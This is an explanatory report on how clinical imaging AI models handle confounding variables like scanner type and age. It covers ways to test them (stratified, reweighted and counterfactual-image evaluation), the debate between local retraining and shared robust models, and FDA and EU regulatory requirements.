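The team should first establish how V is causally related to the disease, because no calculation can make up for a mistake here. If V is linked to the disease only through how the data were collected, as with the type of scanner, the team should consider making the model ignore V or adapt to it. If V helps cause the disease, as age and BMI do, the model should include it. If V results from the diagnosis, as a chest drain does, a model for undiagnosed patients should ignore it.

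Some variables fit more than one description. Doctors draw pen marks around moles they find suspicious, so a mark reflects a judgement about the mole as well as the doctor's habits. Butler and colleagues recommend suppressing the marks, either by removing them from the photographs or by training for invariance, because the mole is still visible. If V changes how the disease appears, as when one scanner makes shadows fainter, adapting the model or retraining it locally will usually preserve more of the disease signal than suppressing V.

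The next consideration is whether the doctor will know V at the bedside. Almost every record contains the patient's age, so a model can use it without extra data collection. If a variable that causes the disease is often missing, the team may have to leave it out and retrain or recalibrate the model at each hospital. When measuring a variable requires an invasive test, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 50, the team subtracts 1/50, or 0.02, from the net benefit of the model that needs the test.

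The choice also depends on where the model will be used. A hospital that trains a model for its own patients can let it use the scanner for as long as the association lasts. If the model is going to one known hospital, the team can adapt it using images from that hospital without diagnoses, or retrain it if there are enough diagnosed patients. A company that sells one model to hospitals it knows little about can do neither before the sale, so it has more reason to make the model ignore a spurious V. For the company, p is the share of its customers who have the same association as the source. In the worked example, the unrestricted model is better only if p exceeds 75%.

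The association a model relies on can break even if the model is only ever used at one hospital. Butler and colleagues list several ways in which a hospital's data change over time. A software update can alter the images. One widely used coding system had no diagnosis code for COVID-19 until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A more sensitive test can move patients into a later disease stage even though their health hasn't changed. If there is a 10% chance each year that such a change breaks the association, the chance that it still holds after three years is 73%, just below the break-even point. A hospital has more reason to retrain the model regularly if changes are slow and diagnoses become available quickly, and more reason to make it ignore V if changes are sudden or diagnoses take years to confirm.

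Finally, the team should consider which patients each model misses. At the home hospital, the unrestricted model misses 20 of the 200 sick patients and the invariant model misses 40. But the unrestricted model's 20 include every sick patient scanned on scanner B, while the invariant model misses only four on scanner B and 36 on scanner A. If scanner B is the portable machine for patients who are too ill to move, a hospital may reasonably accept a lower average net benefit to find most of the sick patients scanned on it. When V is age, the same concern favours including it, because a model that can't use age underestimates the risk of older patients at every hospital.

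### How to test the candidates

The basic test is to split the results by the confounding variable V and the outcome Y, which shows errors that are hidden in an overall score. If V is the scanner, A or B, the four groups are sick patients on A, sick patients on B, healthy patients on A and healthy patients on B.

The team can also use the four results to predict performance at other hospitals. The unrestricted model finds 100% of the sick patients scanned on A and none of those scanned on B. If a new hospital scans 70% of its sick patients on A, the model's sensitivity there should be 70%. This calculation assumes that images from each group of patients look the same at both hospitals, so it doesn't account for a new type of scanner or a more severe form of the disease.

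Reweighting the test set does the same job in one step and also works for AUROC and calibration. Each patient's weight is the frequency of their combination of V and Y at the target hospital divided by its frequency at the source. For a target hospital with the same prevalence and half of its patients on each scanner, the 20 sick patients on B and the 80 healthy patients on A each count five times, and everyone else counts 0.56 times.

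Both tests depend on small groups. With 20 sick patients on scanner B, a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of nine percentage points. After the reweighting, the 1,000 test patients carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. A team that can choose its test patients should therefore collect extra cases from the rare groups.

A third approach is to test the model on edited images, as *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, September 2026) proposes. An image generator produces 16 versions of each X-ray, covering two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. The edits are meant to leave everything else about the patient unchanged. The team then measures how much the model's predictions vary between the versions, along with the model's average and worst-case log loss.

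Researchers tried this on networks that detect pleural effusion. They made some of the networks unfair on purpose, either by raising the predicted log-odds for every woman or by removing patients from the training data to create an association with sex or age. The CheXpert test set had equal numbers of men and women, and the same prevalence in each sex and age group.

| Network | Log loss on original images | Average log loss on edited images |
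|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.444 | 0.594 |
| Women's log-odds raised by 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 |
| Women's log-odds raised by 1 | 0.443 | 0.771 |
| Women's log-odds raised by 2 | 0.502 | 0.919 |
| Training data most strongly skewed by sex | 0.443 | 0.699 |
| Training data most strongly skewed by age | 0.512 | 0.758 |

The standard network and the one with the strongest skew by sex have almost the same ordinary loss, but their losses on edited images differ. Measuring AUROC separately in men and women would not have revealed the raised log-odds either. The measures of how much predictions vary don't require diagnoses, so a hospital could calculate them on its own recent images before anyone has confirmed which patients were sick.

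The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested networks from CheXpert on MIMIC, editing the images changed the standard network's yes-or-no answer 14.3% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the network with the strongest skew by sex. The standard network may rely on age and sex, or the generator may have altered signs of disease along with them. And if age affects the risk of disease, a prediction that changes with age isn't necessarily a mistake. The test is more useful for comparing two models with the same generator than for certifying a single model. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend combining it with checks of the generator and tests on outside data.

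### One robust model or many local ones

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospitals should stop expecting one model to work everywhere. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, and a model that succeeds on a few of them may still fail at the next hospital. Many models also use information about how a hospital operates. They write that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

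One proposal is for each hospital to test a model on its own past patients, then run it in silent mode, recording its predictions without showing them to doctors. The hospital would then compare the predictions with what happened, adjust the model to the local data, and repeat the test at intervals. After criticism of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely discussed commercial warning system, its developer announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one good validation result is not enough, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time.

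Researchers propose a huge number of new clinical models every year, and Butler and colleagues would rather see fewer, robust models that many hospitals can share. Retraining a model takes computing power and time that a hospital may not have. It can also conflict with privacy law, since the retrained model may memorise details of the patients it learned from. A model that relies on stable signs of disease gives a hospital a dependable minimum level of performance from the first day.

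The two sides disagree less about testing than about what to do with the results. A hospital can validate a shared model locally, which is compatible with the argument for robustness. Local retraining is riskier when the confounding variable V has a spurious association with the outcome, because the retrained model learns the local association. Repeated validation reveals the problem only after that association has changed.

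The loss when an association vanishes depends on how quickly the hospital notices. In the net-benefit example, a hospital with 1,000 patients a year gains the equivalent of 29 true positives annually by using the scanner. If the association vanishes, the hospital loses about 22 if it takes three months to switch to the invariant model, which is less than one year's gain, and 173 if it takes two years, which is about six years' gain. Local models that exploit V therefore make sense for diseases that doctors confirm within days, at hospitals with the staff to check. For a small hospital, or a diagnosis that takes years, the shared invariant model is the better starting point.

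Monitoring a model's performance can also miss harm once doctors act on the predictions. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients and still discriminate well after deployment. If a model wrongly predicts that a group of patients will die even with treatment, doctors may withhold treatment, and the patients' deaths then make the prediction look correct. A hospital should therefore also track patients' outcomes, ideally comparing them with those of similar patients whose doctors didn't see the predictions.

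### What regulators ask for

In the United States, software that analyses medical images or signals can't use the exemption from device rules that covers some decision-support tools, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, which describes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance of January 2026. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends validating performance across representative populations, addressing bias early and monitoring for drift after the device reaches the market, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI as health care*. These recommendations are non-binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency made finalising them a priority for the next 12 months.

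The FDA's final guidance on changing a device after approval, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a developer describe in advance which changes it will make to a model and how it will assess them. Developers who intend to retrain or adapt a model at each hospital would need to think about such a plan early.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. For AI medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment, these duties will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing device law already gives equivalent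 protection. The duties may still change, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 that the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Regulation*). Mondaq's 2026 outlook for device makers lists the proposal as still before the European Parliament and the Council.
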